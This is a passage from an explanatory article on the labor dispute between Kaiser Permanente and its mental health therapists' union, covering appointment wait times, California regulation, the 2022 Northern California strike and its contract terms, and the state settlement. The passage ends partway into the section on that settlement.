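# Strikes by Kaiser Permanente's mental health workers, from therapist shortages (2022) to artificial intelligence (2026)

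## Kaiser, the therapists' union and their dispute before 2022

Kaiser Permanente, based in Oakland, California, sells health insurance and runs the hospitals and clinics that treat the people it insures. Its mental health and addiction staff in California belong to the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW). They are psychologists, social workers, marriage and family therapists, counselors and, in the south of the state, psychiatric nurses, all called "therapists" here.

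Kaiser and the therapists' union have been at odds for most of the time since 2010, chiefly over how many therapists Kaiser employs and how long patients wait to see them. The therapists struck for ten weeks in Northern California in 2022 and for 196 days in Southern California in 2024 and 2025. In March 2026 the northern therapists struck again for one day, and this time the union said Kaiser was preparing to replace their work with artificial intelligence. The staffing dispute is much older and has a lot to do with Kaiser's unusual structure.

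### An insurer that hires its own therapists

Three legally separate groups of entities share the Kaiser name, according to the *Final Report of a Routine Medical Survey* (2013) by the California Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC), which regulates health plans in the state. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan is the insurer and holds the state license. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals is the second group. The third is the Permanente Medical Groups, for-profit physician organizations, one in the north and one in the south, which provide most of the outpatient mental health care. In 2012 the health plan had more than 6.8 million members in California, split almost evenly between the two regions.

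Patients with conventional insurance who cannot get an appointment at one clinic can try another in the network. Kaiser members mostly use Kaiser's own facilities, so the number of therapists the medical groups hire largely determines how many appointments are available. In 2015 Kaiser Foundation Health Plan told the state that it also had contracts with external providers, such as Value Options, to cover sudden swings in demand, but Kaiser decides how much outside care to buy. A dispute about therapists' workloads has therefore always been a dispute about patients' waits as well. NUHW presents its staffing demands as demands on behalf of patients, while Kaiser has tended to treat complaints about patient care as a way for the union to get a better contract.

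A group that broke away from SEIU, one of the largest American unions, founded NUHW after SEIU took direct control of its big Northern California health care local. Kaiser dates the founding to 2009, while Labor Notes' *Kaiser Clinicians Go on the Offensive for Patient Access* dates it to 2010. The new union stayed out of the two union groupings through which more than 100,000 other Kaiser workers bargain, and it criticized their cooperative relationship with management. In a January 2015 statement quoted by the public broadcaster KQED, John Nelson, a Kaiser vice president, said NUHW represented fewer than 5,000 of the company's 175,000 employees.

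NUHW bargains for the northern and southern therapists separately. The northern unit, then nearly 2,000 people, reached a four-year agreement in October 2022 (Kaiser Permanente, *KP and NUHW reach tentative agreement*, 2022). The southern unit, about 2,400 people, ratified a four-year agreement in May 2025 (Kaiser Permanente, *New NUHW contract ratified*, 2025). Labor contracts commonly forbid strikes while they are in force, so with different contract dates, one region can be working under a new contract while the other is on strike. Before 2022, the two regions still struck together.

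### What the law allows strikers

Federal law protects the right to strike, but the degree of protection depends on why workers walk out, when, and with how much notice. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) applies this law, and its General Counsel outlines it in *The Right to Strike*.

Workers who strike for better pay, hours or conditions are economic strikers. Their employer cannot legally fire them, but it can hire permanent replacements. According to the NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike*, a striker who has been permanently replaced cannot immediately reclaim the job when the strike ends but has priority for suitable openings.

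An unfair labor practice strike protests an alleged breach of labor law by the employer, such as a refusal to bargain in good faith. These strikers get their jobs back even if the employer has to dismiss their replacements. According to the NLRB, a strike qualifies if it is "in whole or in part" about unfair labor practices. A union with grievances over staffing and pay therefore has a good reason to file charges as well and call its strike an unfair labor practice strike. If the employer contests that label, the NLRB has to decide what the strike was really about.

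In an "open-ended" strike, the union sets no date for going back to work. The term has no legal status of its own. Most strikes in health care are short. *NLRB Moves to Strengthen Unions' Hand in Bargaining*, in The National Law Review, explains that a walkout of a day or two can cost a hospital millions of dollars in replacement staff and preparations, while each worker loses a day or two of pay. In an open-ended strike, the workers' losses mount as well. But a union can't count on repeating short strikes indefinitely, because the National Labor Relations Board has held that a plan to strike, return and strike again is unprotected, though its General Counsel has urged it to reconsider.

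Sympathy strikers have no dispute of their own and stop work to support others. The law protects them too, but the NLRB's *Important information about strikes* names two possible grounds for losing that protection and does not generalize beyond them. Their own contract may contain a no-strike clause that covers sympathy strikes, and in health care a union must give the employer and the federal mediation service at least ten days' written notice of any strike. NUHW's *Statewide Strike Questions and Answers* went further, assuring members of another Kaiser union that they could honor a picket line even if their own union had given no notice.

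### A prompt first appointment and a late second one

During the early dispute, California's timely-access regulations, enforced by the DMHC, required health plans to offer a first non-urgent appointment with a therapist within ten business days of the patient's request. The limit was fifteen business days for specialist physicians, including psychiatrists, and 48 hours for urgent care that needed no prior approval. The regulations set no comparable limit for follow-up visits, which a clinic could schedule in advance at whatever interval the treating clinician judged consistent with professional standards.

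Suppose a patient calls a clinic on Monday, August 2, 2021. The clinic meets its deadline of ten business days by booking an intake for Monday, August 16. Much of this first assessment is about what kind of help the patient should get. The therapist who will treat the patient has no openings for the next six weeks, so the second appointment falls on September 27, eight weeks after the call.

The dates are invented, but the interval is not extreme. NUHW claimed in 2019 that Kaiser patients routinely waited six to eight weeks for therapy appointments. In NUHW's *Kaiser Permanente mental health clinicians to kick-off 5-day strike Monday throughout California* (2019), dated December 13, the therapist Vicki Hoskins said that a patient finishing an intake at her clinic that day would have to wait until late March, more than three months, to come back. Such waits can develop because therapists'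 hours are limited, every intake takes time that could have gone to a returning patient, and only the intake has a firm deadline.

Separate parity laws, the federal Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act of 2008 and California's own statutes, require a plan to cover mental health care on the same terms as other medical care. For example, a plan may not require special approval for therapy if it requires none for comparable medical treatment. Equal terms do not ensure that a therapist is available, which is why the deadlines matter so much in this dispute. The two kinds of law overlap when a plan cannot provide necessary mental health treatment on time within its own network. California then requires the plan to arrange and cover treatment outside the network.

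### The complaint of 2011 and the $4 million fine

In November 2011, while trying to negotiate its first contract with Kaiser, NUHW sent the DMHC a 34-page complaint that described Kaiser's mental health services as "sorely understaffed." On January 6, 2012, the department opened a survey of Kaiser's mental health care, which it described as one of the routine surveys it conducts of every plan at least once every three years. *Government Imposes $4 Million Fine on Kaiser*, a press release from the nurses' union National Nurses United, attributed the survey to the complaint, and the timing is consistent with either explanation.

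The survey supported much of what the union had said about waits. Kaiser had reported an area as compliant if its average wait was 14 calendar days or less, which it treated as equivalent to ten business days. At one Southern California medical center, the monthly average stayed between eight and 14 days from February 2011 to February 2012, so the center counted as compliant throughout. When the California Department of Managed Health Care checked individual appointments, it found that over 1,700 of 6,479, or 26 percent, had missed the limit. In May 2011 the share was 40 percent.

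Some Northern California facilities kept paper waiting lists, or asked patients to call back when the next block of appointments opened, so the recorded wait started later than the real one. At one northern center, about 7 percent of first appointments in June and July 2011 involved a wait of more than 15 days, compared with an average of 60 percent from September to January. For ten months in a row, fewer than half of appointments at one center in the south met the standard.

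Kaiser gave the DMHC several causes: many staff absent at once, rising enrollment, economic conditions, slow recruitment and a lack of office space for new hires. Slow recruitment is consistent with a shortage of therapists, but the lack of office space was a problem Kaiser could fix. The DMHC also objected to how Kaiser's separate entities divided the work. The health plan had found the long waits but left the medical groups and medical centers to deal with them, though the plan itself was legally responsible.

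The survey also found that Kaiser had handed out information sheets stating that individual counseling would not be a covered benefit. The DMHC called such statements errors, according to California Healthline's *State Report Finds Deficiencies in Kaiser’s Mental Health Services*, because the plan had to cover serious mental illnesses on the same terms as medical conditions.

The department published its findings in March 2013 and sent the case to its enforcement office. NUHW's *Documentation*, a list of the state's papers, dates a formal accusation and a cease and desist order to June 24, 2013, and the announcement of a $4 million fine to the next day. The fine was the second-largest in the department's history, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kaiser Hit With $4 Million Fine For Poor Access to Mental Health Care* (2013). The largest, $10 million, was against the insurer Anthem Blue Cross in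 2008. Nelson called Kaiser's penalty "unwarranted and excessive" in The Sacramento Bee's *Kaiser mental health care lacking, state says*, and Kaiser appealed.

Some later accounts, such as CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026), date the fine to 2014, the year Kaiser dropped its appeal and agreed to pay. There was no settlement, though NUHW's *Kaiser Permanente admits guilt* (2014) reports that Kaiser had tried to reach one in the preceding weeks. The union's headline overstates what Kaiser conceded, because Kaiser still protested that the fine was excessive when it announced the withdrawal on September 9, 2014, as Bloomberg Law's *Kaiser Pays $4M Fine, Announces Improved Mental Health-Care Services* (2014) reports. Kaiser said it dropped the appeal to focus on improving care, according to The Press Democrat's *Kaiser agrees to pay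 $4 million fine over mental health services*.

The DMHC checked again and reported in February 2015 that problems remained. This time it also looked at follow-up visits, in 297 patient records drawn at random from facilities with known access problems. In its reply, Kaiser Foundation Health Plan cited the department's overall figures, which showed that first appointments were on time in 91 percent of cases in the north and 96 percent in the south, and follow-up visits in 82 and 93 percent. Where a record did not show what follow-up timing the clinician had judged appropriate, the department applied the limit for first appointments. Kaiser objected that the regulations left the timing of follow-up to clinical judgment. It was right about the regulations, and the union wanted to close that gap. Even on these figures, which are far more favorable to Kaiser than any the union published, follow-up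 visits were late more often than first appointments.

The reply also contains Kaiser's best evidence of effort. Kaiser had increased its number of therapists by 25 percent, from 1,105 in 2011 to 1,378 in early 2014, while its California membership had grown by about 8 percent, so it had roughly 16 percent more therapists per member. The state was not satisfied and reached a further agreement with Kaiser in 2017 over the remaining deficiencies, which The Press Democrat covered in *Kaiser and state officials reach settlement agreement*. The California Department of Managed Health Care's *DMHC, Kaiser Permanente Reach Settlement Agreement* (2023) describes a much larger agreement, worth $200 million.

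### The strikes of 2015, 2018 and 2019

In 2015, KQED counted three strikes by NUHW members against Kaiser in a little over four years. The best documented lasted from January 12 to 16, 2015. Rodriguez (2015), in *Kaiser's 2,600 mental health workers strike in California*, reported that psychologists, therapists and social workers across the state had walked out to demand timely care. NUHW counted 65 picket lines in 35 cities, and Local 39 of the Operating Engineers struck in sympathy. Kaiser blamed NUHW, which Nelson said was the only union that had been unable or unwilling to reach a contract with Kaiser since 2009.

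The contract came later that year, after the union had threatened an open-ended strike at 50 northern facilities. Its most original term limited the number of new patients a therapist could take relative to returning ones. Clement Papazian, a longtime Kaiser social worker, told Labor Notes that if intakes rose over a period of time, Kaiser had to hire. This directly addressed the problem of the second appointment, because every intake creates a need for return visits, and the clinic could no longer meet its deadline for intakes by neglecting those visits.

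Three years later, the therapists Labor Notes interviewed called the formula a failure. Kristin Quinn Siegel said that the ratio "was not enough," and Papazian said that Kaiser was not honoring the formula. The first complaint called for a better formula and the second for enforcement, and the union went into the 2018 talks arguing both.

The 2015 contract also gave therapists raises and bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000, in recognition of more than five years without an agreement. Kaiser Permanente said in 2018 that the union had also accepted a goal for therapists to spend an average of 75 percent of their time seeing patients. The pension gap between north and south began then. Kaiser imposed a 401(k) savings plan in place of the traditional pension for new hires in the south, but withdrew the same demand in the north when NUHW threatened the open-ended strike.

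The contract ran out in September 2018, the talks went badly, and a five-day strike began on December 10. NUHW (2018) put the number of strikers at 4,000 and called the strike the largest by mental health workers in US history. Not all of the 4,000 were mental health workers, because the union's own list includes dietitians, audiologists and health educators. Members of the California Nurses Association and the engineers' Local 39 struck in sympathy.

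Before the strike, Kaiser said publicly that it had increased its number of therapists by 30 percent since 2015, adding more than 500 despite a nationwide shortage of mental health professionals, and had spent $175 million on new and refurbished clinics. It argued that the union's real aim was higher pay, though its therapists already earned well above the going rate in California. Kaiser also said the union wanted therapists to spend less than 75 percent of their time with patients and wanted to stop the company from using outside therapists, and that both changes would mean fewer appointments.

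Some of this was fair. NUHW did want the same raises and benefits as other Kaiser unions, as its president, Sal Rosselli, said. Kaiser's point about therapists' time is harder to judge. Therapists use indirect patient care time for notes, messages, preparation and calls to other services. Kaiser was right that more of this time means fewer appointments if the number of therapists is fixed, but the union's main argument was that the number should not be fixed.

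NUHW replied that hiring had not caught up with growth. Papazian said that patient numbers had risen steeply and that many therapists were leaving. NUHW's *Kaiser Permanente Mental Health Clinicians in California Announce 5-day Strike* (2018) put the ratio at about one full-time-equivalent clinician per 3,000 members, nearly the same as in 2015, and reported a Kaiser profit of $2.9 billion for the first nine months of 2018. Kaiser's 30 percent figure and the union's unchanged ratio can both be true if membership grew about as fast as the staff, or if many of the new therapists worked part time. Neither figure shows how many members were seeking therapy, which matters most for wait times.

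Outside evidence suggests that other providers had long waits too. Psychiatric News' *California Joins Six States in Setting Standards for MH/SUD Appointment Wait Times* cites a pre-pandemic study in which patients at community clinics nationwide waited an average of 48 days from referral to first appointment. So the shortage was probably real. But Kaiser hired 500 therapists during three years of it, and a shortage does little to explain why therapists would leave once hired.

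Early in 2019, after 22 bargaining sessions, Kaiser made some concessions on working conditions. Kaiser Permanente's *Bargaining update and message to KP mental health therapists* describes an offer of protected indirect patient care time, more control for therapists over their schedules and a new 1:6 ratio for ongoing care. The offer did not secure a deal. The union called another strike for November, postponed it when Kaiser's chief executive, Bernard Tyson, died, and held it on December 16–20, 2019. Like the previous strike, it lasted five days and involved 4,000 workers by the union's count. Local 39 struck in sympathy at the northern sites.

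In a survey that NUHW publicized before this strike, 77 percent of Kaiser's clinicians said that every day they had to book return visits later than was clinically appropriate. Nearly three quarters said that waits had grown over the previous two years. The union surveyed its own members during a contract fight, so the results are not neutral evidence, but the respondents were the people making the bookings. Kaiser kept its hospitals and offices open during the strike, and an executive told the San Fernando Valley Business Journal that it would reschedule some non-urgent appointments where necessary, which meant a longer wait for some patients.

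### SB 221

After failing to get prompt follow-up visits through a contract, NUHW sought them through a bill carried by state senator Scott Wiener. The California Legislature's *Health care coverage* (2021), an official analysis, lists the union as the bill's source and records a vote of 76 to 0 in the Assembly. The governor signed the bill on October 8, 2021.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 221* (SB 221, 2021) requires health plans to offer patients in a course of treatment a non-urgent follow-up appointment with a therapist within ten business days of the previous one. This requirement took effect on July 1, 2022. The patient in the example above, whose intake was on August 16, would have had a right to a second appointment by August 30 instead of September 27. The legislators called the old arrangement a loophole and found that it had become more harmful during the pandemic,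 because plans had met rising demand by providing first appointments while follow-up care fell further behind.

The wait may be longer if the treating clinician decides, and notes in the record, that the delay will not harm the patient's health. Another provision covers triage, the first screening to determine how urgently a patient needs care. An unlicensed employee who takes a patient's call may ask questions on behalf of licensed staff, but may not use the answers to assess the patient or decide when the patient needs to be seen. This provision drew little notice in 2021 compared with the ten-day limit, but it later became central to the union's complaints about call-center scripts.

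Kaiser said it supported the intent of the law. The union considered hiring essential, and Brandi Plumley, a Kaiser therapist in Vallejo who had lobbied for the bill, told NUHW that improvement had to start with Kaiser hiring more clinicians.

The two sides were disputing the exception within three weeks of its taking effect. In a complaint to the DMHC dated July 19, 2022, NUHW (2022) described new drop-down menus in Kaiser's electronic records. A therapist who recommended a return visit within ten business days but could find no opening had to choose an entry stating that the longer interval would not harm the patient, with no option to record that it would. The therapist also had to fill in a form of about ten questions and meet a manager. The union attached Kaiser's training slides, which correctly describe the exception as the treating clinician's decision and confirm the manager review.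 The complaint relies on screen images from the charting system for the wording of the menus.

NUHW gave the same cause as in 2011. It told the department that most therapists' schedules were full for the next four to eight weeks. A clinic with schedules that full cannot offer a visit within ten business days, whatever its software allows. The meetings with managers also took time from indirect patient care, for which a full-time therapist at most northern clinics had five hours a week.

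## The ten-week strike in Northern California, 2022

About 2,000 Kaiser therapists in Northern California and the Central Valley went on strike on August 15, 2022, for almost ten weeks. They had already accepted Kaiser's offer on pay. They still wanted more time between appointments to work on their cases, and commitments requiring Kaiser to hire when patients waited too long for a return visit.

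### A year of talks

Negotiations opened on July 22, 2021, while SB 221 was still before the legislature, and the union designed its first proposal to make Kaiser meet the bill's ten-day limit. Under the proposal, as described in NUHW's *Mental health parity bill advances as Kaiser bargaining gets underway* (2021), Kaiser would have to hire more therapists whenever it could not consistently offer return appointments within ten business days. Individual therapists would not have to schedule new patients while return visits were running late. A joint committee would review staffing plans, an arbitrator would settle disagreements, and at least half of the therapists would be able to work from home.

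The contract expired in September 2021. Labor Notes' *Kaiser Strikers Insist You Should Be Able to Get an Appointment* reports that about 100 workers struck on Martin Luther King Jr. Day in January 2022 because Kaiser had agreed to recognize the holiday and then backed out. In June the members authorized their first open-ended strike.

According to Kaiser Permanente's *KP-NUHW Bargaining Update, July 22, 2022* (2022), the two sides' wage proposals were about 1 percent apart until the union submitted a new proposal that widened the gap. The union accepted Kaiser's wage offer before the strike began, but the two sides could not agree on workload.

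The southern therapists did not join the strike. They had recently reached their own agreement with Kaiser, and a union spokesperson told Capital & Main that it barred them from striking.

### Time between appointments

The most contested number was the share of a therapist's schedule that Kaiser reserved for indirect patient care, which was 15 percent under the old contract. Kaiser had offered 17 percent by early August and raised its offer to 18 percent on August 12, three days before the strike.

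In KQED's *Kaiser Mental Health Workers in Northern California Begin 'Open-Ended' Strike* (2022), Kaiser converted the percentages into hours. Its offer would raise the weekly allowance from 6 hours to 7.2, while the union wanted 9. In a 40-hour week, that would leave 32.8 hours for patients under Kaiser's plan and 31 under the union's. People's World's *Kaiser mental health clinicians in California strike for better patient service* described the union's demand as up to 30 more minutes a day, slightly less than the increase Kaiser said the union wanted.

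Most therapists probably had less than six hours. The contract that ended the strike applies the percentage only to the hours left after meetings, supervision, testing and similar duties. If the old contract did the same, a therapist with 35 hours left had about five and a quarter hours for indirect care, close to the five hours that NUHW had reported at most clinics.

Kaiser described this time as administrative. Deb Catsavas, its head of human resources in Northern California, said that therapists' primary role was to treat patients. Jeffery Chen-Harding, a social worker on the San Francisco picket line, said he used the time to call people in crisis and to read up on patients he was about to meet.

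Video appointments had made the problem worse. Jennifer Browning, a social worker on the union's bargaining committee, said that patients rarely cancelled now that therapists saw them remotely. Therapists had used the hours freed by cancellations for notes and calls, and now had to fit more of that work into the time officially set aside for it.

Both sides used SB 221 to support their positions. The union said Kaiser needed more therapists to comply with the law, and that tolerable workloads would help to keep them. Kaiser repeated its 2018 argument that indirect care time reduced the number of appointments it could offer, and said it now needed those appointments to comply.

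### Waits, departures and hiring

NUHW's most specific evidence on waits came from internal Kaiser documents cited in its strike notice, *More than 2,000 Kaiser Permanente mental health clinicians to start open-ended strike* (2022). Patients first assessed on June 13 faced a wait for their follow-up of a month in San Francisco, more than two months in Sacramento, and three months or longer in other places. Those assessments were shortly before SB 221 took effect, but therapists described similar waits afterward. At a state senate hearing on August 10, the triage therapist Sarah Soroken testified that most patients in her area with moderate to severe symptoms waited more than three months for their first therapy appointment.

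Mary Watanabe, the director of the DMHC, told the same hearing that complaints from Kaiser members had risen 20 percent from 2020 to 2021, and that her department had begun a special survey of Kaiser before SB 221 took effect. People's World's *Kaiser mental health clinicians to start open-ended strike Aug. 15* reports that the senators had invited Kaiser and other health plans to testify, but that none took part.

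The union complained that Kaiser set no upper limit on how many patients it assigned to a therapist. The union put staffing in Northern California at about one full-time-equivalent therapist per 2,600 members, compared with the one per 3,000 it had given in 2018. If the two figures cover comparable populations, Kaiser had about 15 percent more therapists per member than four years earlier, and the union was wrong to imply that Kaiser had let staffing decline. But both sides agreed that the pandemic had brought in far more patients, so waits could lengthen even as the ratio improved.

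Therapists were also leaving faster. According to KQED's *We're at a crisis point*, the union counted 668 departures between June 2021 and May 2022, up from 335 the previous year. Of 200 departed workers the union surveyed, 85 percent said their workload was unsustainable or they lacked time to finish their work, and 76 percent said they had been unable to treat patients in line with standards of care. The union ran the survey while preparing for a strike, and it may have heard mostly from the unhappiest of those who left. The count of departures is stronger evidence because Kaiser could have checked it against its payroll.

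Kaiser replied that it had hired nearly 200 clinicians since January 2021, had started a $500,000 recruitment initiative and was competing for staff in a national shortage. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the union's. A northern unit of 2,000 that lost 668 people in a year and gained only 200 in 19 months would have shrunk by hundreds, and neither side reported such a decline. Either Kaiser's 200 was a net increase or the union's 668 included therapists outside Northern California.

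The two sides also disagreed about how to interpret the shortage. Counties, school districts and nonprofits were short of therapists too, so Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker on the union's bargaining team, went too far when she said the only shortage was of clinicians willing to work for Kaiser. But Matt Artz, the union's spokesman, said that some of the therapists leaving Kaiser were going to telehealth start-ups, which offered good money and work from home, and others to private practice. These therapists were still working in California, and Kaiser might have kept some of them with better conditions.

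This bears on Kaiser's main objection to the union's demand. Across 2,000 therapists, the difference between 7.2 and 9 hours a week comes to at most 3,600 hours, roughly what 116 full-time therapists would spend with patients each week on the union's preferred schedule. But if the extra time had prevented even a fifth of the departures the union counted, Kaiser would have gained more hours with patients than it lost.

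### Care during the strike

On July 31, two weeks before the walkout, NUHW (2022) wrote to the DMHC asking it to protect patients. The union said the therapists covered about 50,000 appointments a week and generally treated Kaiser's most seriously ill mental health patients, while contractors such as Beacon and AbleTo often took the milder cases. In earlier strikes, Kaiser had cancelled tens of thousands of appointments while continuing to collect premiums. The union argued that the state's rules on out-of-network care now made this plainly illegal.

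The letter served both the patients and the union's bargaining position. Kaiser would save money on wages during a strike if it could simply cancel appointments, but the strike would be expensive if it had to buy thousands of appointments a week from other providers. The union wanted the DMHC to demand a detailed plan for replacement care, inspect clinics in person and announce penalties in advance.

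The department began by asking Kaiser to explain how it would keep to the legal time limits. DMHC's *Kaiser Foundation Health Plan Northern California Behavioral Health Clinician Strike* (2022), a letter sent on Friday, August 5, gave Kaiser until the end of Monday to answer. The department asked whether patients could keep their existing appointment times with a different provider, how a substitute would get the regular therapist's notes, and who would staff emergency rooms. At the senate hearing that week, Watanabe said that the law "allows no flexibility during a strike."

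On August 11 the union filed a complaint accusing Kaiser of cancelling thousands of appointments. According to Courthouse News' *Mental health workers on strike at hospital giant Kaiser* (2022), the union supplied emails about Bay Area clinics that were refusing to book patients, cancelling visits or saying they could not check on existing patients during the strike. Kaiser acknowledged that it might have to reschedule some non-urgent appointments.

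The Sacramento Bee reported that the DMHC's help center received 19 complaints from patients between August 15 and 20. That is a small number compared with 50,000 weekly appointments, but few patients know they can complain to a state regulator. On August 22 the department opened an enforcement investigation, citing the potential for immediate harm to patients. Kaiser told Healthcare Dive that its psychiatrists, managers and other licensed staff were filling in, and that it was working on agreements with hundreds of community therapists to open their schedules for at least two months.

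Despite these measures, Kaiser cancelled 111,803 behavioral health appointments during the strike, affecting 63,808 patients, according to DMHC documents cited by the Los Angeles Times. The department said the true number could be higher. If the therapists normally handled 50,000 appointments a week, as the union said, Kaiser cancelled more than a fifth of their usual appointments over the ten weeks. The investigation ended in the $200 million settlement of 2023.

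### From 18 percent to a mediator

Each side blamed the other for the breakdown of talks on the weekend before the strike. NUHW said Kaiser had rejected a comprehensive settlement proposal. Kaiser said in its *Message to therapists, Sept. 2, 2022* (2022) that the union had rejected the company's last offer outright on August 13 and told it to expect no further response.

When the two sides met again in early September, Kaiser repeated its offer of 18 percent and proposed adding support staff to take over tasks that did not need a therapist's license. The union had invited several hundred members to listen in. Kaiser complained in its *KP-NUHW Bargaining Update, Sept. 8, 2022* (2022) that dozens of them tried to speak at once and made serious negotiation impossible.

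A week later, Kaiser told therapists "we cannot go any further" on indirect care time, though it had made concessions on remote work and on extra pay for temporary and part-time staff. In its *KP-NUHW Bargaining Update, Sept. 15, 2022* (2022), Kaiser argued that going beyond 18 percent would put it out of compliance with SB 221.

In late September, 86 percent of voting members rejected Kaiser's latest offer, by 1,349 votes to 222. Kaiser responded that union leaders had pressed for a no vote and that their demands would reduce patients' access to care. In CBS News' *Strike by Kaiser mental health workers enters 7th week*, Kaiser also said that 60 percent of its therapists were working through the strike, up from the 40 percent it had claimed in August.

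That figure gives Kaiser's case only limited support. If 60 percent of a unit of 2,000 were at work, only about 800 people were still on strike, so at least 500 of the votes against the offer must have come from therapists who had gone back or never left. Kim Hollingsworth Horner, a psychologist on the union's bargaining committee, told Labor Notes that therapists who had returned were among the voters and still supported the strike. After six weeks without pay, going back to work was weak evidence that a therapist liked Kaiser's offer.

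Political pressure grew as the strike went on, with the lieutenant governor and the leaders of both houses of the legislature backing the strikers. *Kaiser mental health clinicians’ strike now in third month*, in People's World, reports that the union's president, Sal Rosselli, credited Governor Gavin Newsom and his health secretary, Mark Ghaly, with getting Kaiser to resume negotiations on October 10.

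The next day Kaiser conditionally offered the 20 percent it had ruled out in September. In *KP-NUHW Bargaining Update, Week of Oct. 10*, Shields and Pruitt told the therapists on the company's behalf that a full-time therapist would get 7.5 hours of indirect care time, including preparation for group sessions, and would commit to seeing 30 patients a week, with some credit for running groups.

The condition mattered because a therapist with a quota of 30 patients may have to find another patient when one fails to turn up. If the quota is 30 bookable hours, the missed appointment still counts, and the therapist can use the hour for notes. Kaiser said that its proposal was in line with industry practice and that the union had refused to discuss how it would work.

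Both sides then agreed to bring in Darrell Steinberg, the mayor of Sacramento, who had led the state senate and long campaigned for better mental health care. Rosselli announced his appointment at a rally in Oakland on October 14. The two sides reached a tentative agreement early on October 18, and the members ratified it on October 20 by 1,561 votes to 36.

In Hawaii, about 50 Kaiser mental health workers began an open-ended strike on August 29, seeking a first contract. Kaiser was asking them to accept wage freezes and cuts to retirement benefits, according to NUHW's *More than 2,000 Kaiser mental health clinicians are striking* (2022). The Hawaii workers were still on strike when the Californians returned to work.

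### What the contract changed

The wage terms were nearly the same as before the strike. The therapists got raises of 4 percent for the first year and 3 percent for each of the next three, which compound to 13.6 percent, and two lump sums of 1 percent. The later bargaining added an extra year, with its raise and the second lump sum. Instead of calculating back pay for the first year's raise, Kaiser paid each full-time therapist $6,300, a sum it had already offered by mid-September.

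The table compares the main terms with what Kaiser had put forward before August 15.

| Term | Old contract | On offer before the strike | Final contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual raises | – | 4%, 3%, 3% | 4%, 3%, 3%, 3% |
| Indirect patient care time | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Gap after which a returning patient counts as new | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| First assessment of a child | 60 minutes | No change announced | 90 minutes, at least temporarily |
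| Joint work on the model of care | Earlier committees | A standing advisory group | The standing group, plus five temporary groups with power to bind Kaiser |
| Expiry | September 2021 | September 2024 | September 2025 |

The press and the union both described the gain in indirect care time as nearly two hours a week, which is correct compared with the old contract. NUHW's *Integrated Behavioral Health Services Collective Bargaining Agreement*, the full text of the deal, gives the example of a therapist with 38 hours left after meetings and case consultation, who gets 7.6 hours of indirect care time. The same therapist would have had 5.7 hours under the old 15 percent rate and 6.8 under Kaiser's pre-strike offer. The strike itself therefore won about 46 minutes a week, and Kaiser had already conceded the rest under the threat of a strike.

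The contract leaves out Kaiser's quota of 30 patients and protects the time better than the October offer would have. Managers may not book appointments during that time without the therapist's consent, and therapists get at least another 30 minutes per group for preparation and charting. But the 20 percent applies only to hours of individual and family therapy in the psychiatry departments. Staff do not get it for work in triage, addiction medicine or case management.

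Because the ratio of new to return appointments stayed at one to five, the change in the definition of a new patient means Kaiser has to set aside more return slots. A patient who came back after 18 months used to take up one return slot but now counts as new, which requires Kaiser to set aside five. Kaiser had proposed the change itself.

The contract's hiring terms are much weaker than the announcements suggested. The union reported that Kaiser had committed to hiring more therapists, but Stecker (2022), in *Kaiser to Boost California Therapist Numbers Under New Contract*, noted that the agreement set no number. If a clinic fails to meet the ratio for more than a month, Kaiser intends to send patients to outside providers. After three months, Kaiser will adjust staffing "as needed," unless the cause is temporary. The union also accepted that Kaiser might have to change the ratio to see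 new patients within the legal deadline.

That last concession contradicted the union's opening proposal of 2021, which would have let therapists stop taking new patients when return visits ran late. The union also got five temporary groups instead of the permanent staffing committee with access to an arbitrator. The groups, each with at least three therapists and three managers, were to work on remote intake, case management, treatment programs for particular conditions, children's first assessments and crisis care. They had between 60 and 150 days to report.

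Kaiser must carry out and pay for the groups' recommendations, and NUHW said this requirement distinguished the groups from earlier committees that had disappointed therapists. But the requirement covers only "mutual recommendations," so the managers in a group could block anything they disliked. NUHW's *Northern California Kaiser therapists win major gains as strike concludes* (2022) reported that Steinberg had agreed to help resolve stalemates, but the contract only invites him, as a courtesy, to two progress meetings.

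The longer assessments for children had a similar limit. Kaiser had to include 90-minute appointments in child therapists' schedules while the group on children's assessments was working. What happened after that depended on the group's recommendations.

The union also gained some smaller terms. Martin Luther King Jr. Day became a paid holiday, and bilingual therapists got an extra $1.50 an hour instead of $1. Short-hour, temporary and per diem staff had received an extra $1 an hour in place of benefits. Kaiser offered $2 in September, but the agreement gave them 10 percent of their hourly rate. Kaiser also dropped a proposal to ban sympathy strikes during the contract, according to NUHW's *IBHS Tentative Agreement* (2022).

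The strike therefore won less than the vote of 1,561 to 36 might suggest. Kaiser agreed to more time between appointments than it had called its limit, but the union settled for a process on staffing. Its members gave up almost ten weeks' pay for these gains. The contract expired on September 30, 2025, when several of the same terms came up for negotiation again.

### Technology in the 2022 dispute

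Artificial intelligence appears to have played no part in this strike. NUHW did not mention it in its opening proposal, strike notice or summary of the agreement, and no article or side letter of the contract is about it.

Technology came up in the talks mainly as a way for therapists to work from home. The union wanted more remote work, and under the contract, local committees of therapists and managers would recommend which services were suited to it and draw up a schedule of remote shifts. The two sides also agreed that the choice between a video and an in-person visit should depend on clinical judgment, the patient's preference and operational need.

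The union came closest to a grievance about software in July, when it complained to the DMHC about new drop-down menus in patients' records. It objected that Kaiser was using the software to control what therapists could write down, but did not suggest that the software could do a therapist's work. The complaint also included Kaiser training slides about Tridiuum, an electronic questionnaire that patients fill in before each appointment to report how they are feeling. The union did not object to the questionnaire, and the contract it signed in October requires therapists to use "outcomes tools" regularly in planning treatment and deciding when it should end.

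## The state and federal settlements over access to care, 2023–2026

On October 11, 2023, almost a year after the northern strike ended, Kaiser signed a $200 million settlement with the DMHC and acknowledged that it did not have enough behavioral health providers, as the union had been telling the department since 2011. Kaiser reached a smaller settlement with the US Department of Labor in February 2026. It now says it consistently meets California's deadlines for appointments, but its published figures leave out much of what patients experience after the first visit.

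### What the state found

The settlement closed the survey that the California Department of Managed Health Care had announced in May 2022 and the department's enforcement investigation. The *Settlement Agreement* dates the start of the investigation to August 12, 2022, three days before the strike, rather than August 22. The department interviewed staff of the health plan and the medical groups and reviewed 100 patients' records. It also had Kaiser analyze how long patients waited for follow-up visits, and the most damaging numbers in the settlement come from that analysis.

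| Follow-up visit, statewide | Within 10 business days, 2022 | Average interval, 2022 | Average interval, July–December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
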